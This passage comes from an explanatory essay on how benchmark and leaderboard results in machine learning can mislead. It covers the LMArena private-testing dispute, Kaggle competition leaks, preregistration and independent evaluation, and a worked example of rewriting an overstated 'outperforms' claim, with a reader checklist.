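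Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much luck could matter. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the benefit of choosing the best variant, but their figures are inconsistent. The paper gives a benefit of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

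LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any provider could submit as many variants as the system could handle. It said the identical copies differed by no more than the margin of error, and the simulation relied on an arbitrary amount of variation. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points, and that the effect fades as new votes arrive.

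That estimate is plausible. A rating from 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 equally good variants should be rated about 14 points too high. A 14-point lead means winning 52% of votes instead of 50%, but it can move a model up several places near the top of a crowded leaderboard.

New votes correct for luck, but not for a company's choice of the variant that Arena's visitors like best. LMArena considers that choice a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. This is true only if the visitors want what other users want and the company releases the variant it chose. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a version of Meta's Maverick model that was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the public one rose to second place.

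Private testing also gives companies more of the visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. When they trained a model on data that was 70% from the Arena, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that this doesn't show the model would improve as much when people vote, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge.

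Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. The site has since adopted some of the proposed changes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its current policy, still lets providers test several variants and see the results privately. But Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. If the released model differs from the one scored before release, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can test it again.

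It is unclear how far such selection distorts benchmarks in general. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated abilities on benchmarks that leading companies report and on benchmarks they don't. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for benchmarks or report them strategically. But the method could not measure the effect directly, so it may have missed some distortion.

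### The case for competition

Despite these problems, competition has produced real progress. On the new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected for ImageNet, the much later PNASNet beat AlexNet by 28 points. Because these photographs weren't in the original test set, selecting models by their scores on that set can't explain the lead. Shared tests also helped revive speech recognition.

In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue that competitions with new, hidden test data provide the strongest evidence available. Independent teams work on the same task over the same period, so nobody can learn from published answers. Each team also tunes its own method, which avoids the weak baselines that arise when one researcher runs everyone else's methods. Sculley and colleagues would treat a test as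 leaked as soon as anyone puts it online or sends it to a model. They accept that other researchers then can't repeat exactly the same test, because they think preventing leaks matters more.

They did this work at Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, but they openly describe its failures. In a contest to detect signals from extraterrestrial life, the organisers had processed the files one class at a time, so the timestamps revealed each file's class. The artificial alien signals also had a different numerical precision from the real background noise, which left a tiny but detectable difference in the averages.

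A well-run competition is strong evidence of which entry did best on one task. But it is a race in Hooker's sense, so it doesn't show why the winner won. The winning score may also be partly luck, even on hidden data, because it is the best of many. This was the case for predictions of school grades in the Fragile Families Challenge.

### Which remedies help

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, data and analysis before seeing the results. In the one preregistered study among the 69, the new method did no better than giving the rare class more weight, duplicating rare examples or doing nothing. Intharah and colleagues can't tell from one case whether registration led to the negative result, since researchers who are willing to register may also be more willing to report one. Registration works best with data that nobody has used yet, because when the test data are already public,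 a researcher can easily run the experiment first and register afterwards.

Journals could also publish more of the negative results that McGreivy and Hakim found missing from research on fluid equations. Hooker wanted journals to accept "miserable failures when their failure enlightens us". But a failure can mean only that the researcher wrote a poor program or tuned it badly, so a negative result is more useful when the experiment can rule that out.

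Independent evaluation deals with selection most directly, because the evaluator has no favourite. But it doesn't guarantee strong baselines. Kovács found that SMOTE beat leaving the data unchanged on average, but he tested neither class weights nor the strongest learning methods. With two strong learning methods, Intharah and colleagues got a higher G-mean by tuning the threshold at which the classifier reports the rare class than by using SMOTE.

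Wording claims more carefully takes no extra work. Oh suggests writing "ranks first on this benchmark" or "achieves lowest average error", and reporting the share of tasks won and the effect size. He concedes that readers may still take "ranks first" to mean superior, and that researchers who hedge are at a disadvantage against those who don't. He therefore wants conferences to require such wording, much as medical journals use checklists for reporting trials.

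The SMOTE studies suggest that requirements work better than advice. A 2006 guide gave researchers a procedure for significance tests, software made the tests easy, and reviewers came to expect them. The share of studies without a test fell from 64% before 2010 to 17% since 2021. Over the same period, the share that chose settings on evaluation data rose from 36% to 54%, and no tool or reviewer routinely prevented it. The added tests can't correct this, because researchers run them on the same data they used to choose the settings. A checklist should therefore include which data researchers used to choose the settings, as well as whether they ran a test.

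### Rewriting a claim

Christodoulou and colleagues give an example of a sentence common in medical imaging papers: "our method outperforms all previously proposed state-of-the-art methods". Suppose the evidence is typical of the papers they studied, with a gain of one percentage point on 500 images. The new method gets 425 right and the best rival 420. It fixes 30 of the rival's errors and makes 25 new ones, so the paired standard error is about 1.5 points. The researchers tried 12 settings for their own method on separate data and ran four rivals with default settings. Their evidence supports this:

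> Our method correctly classified 425 of 500 images from one hospital, and the best of four rival methods correctly classified 420. The 95% interval for the difference is −1.9 to 3.9 percentage points, so this test does not show which is better. We tuned our method but not the rivals.

This version would be harder to publish, but it tells a hospital that it has no reason yet to switch. A reader can test any sentence that contains "outperforms" with these questions:

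- Which rivals did the researchers run, and how old are they? *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of more than 18,000 papers that evaluated AI models, found that the most commonly tested models in early 2026 were still GPT-4o and GPT-4, which date from 2024 and 2023.
- Did the rivals get as much tuning, data and computing time as the new method?
- How large is the gain, on how many independent items, and what is its confidence interval?
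- How many versions and settings did the researchers try, and which data did they use to choose among them?
- On what share of the tasks did the method win, and would it still lead without its best one?
- Could a trivial change, such as longer answers or a lower alarm threshold, raise the score by as much?
- Did the researchers change one part at a time, so that the result shows what caused the gain?
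- Who ran the test, and would they have published a loss?
- Can the reader get the exact version that the researchers tested?
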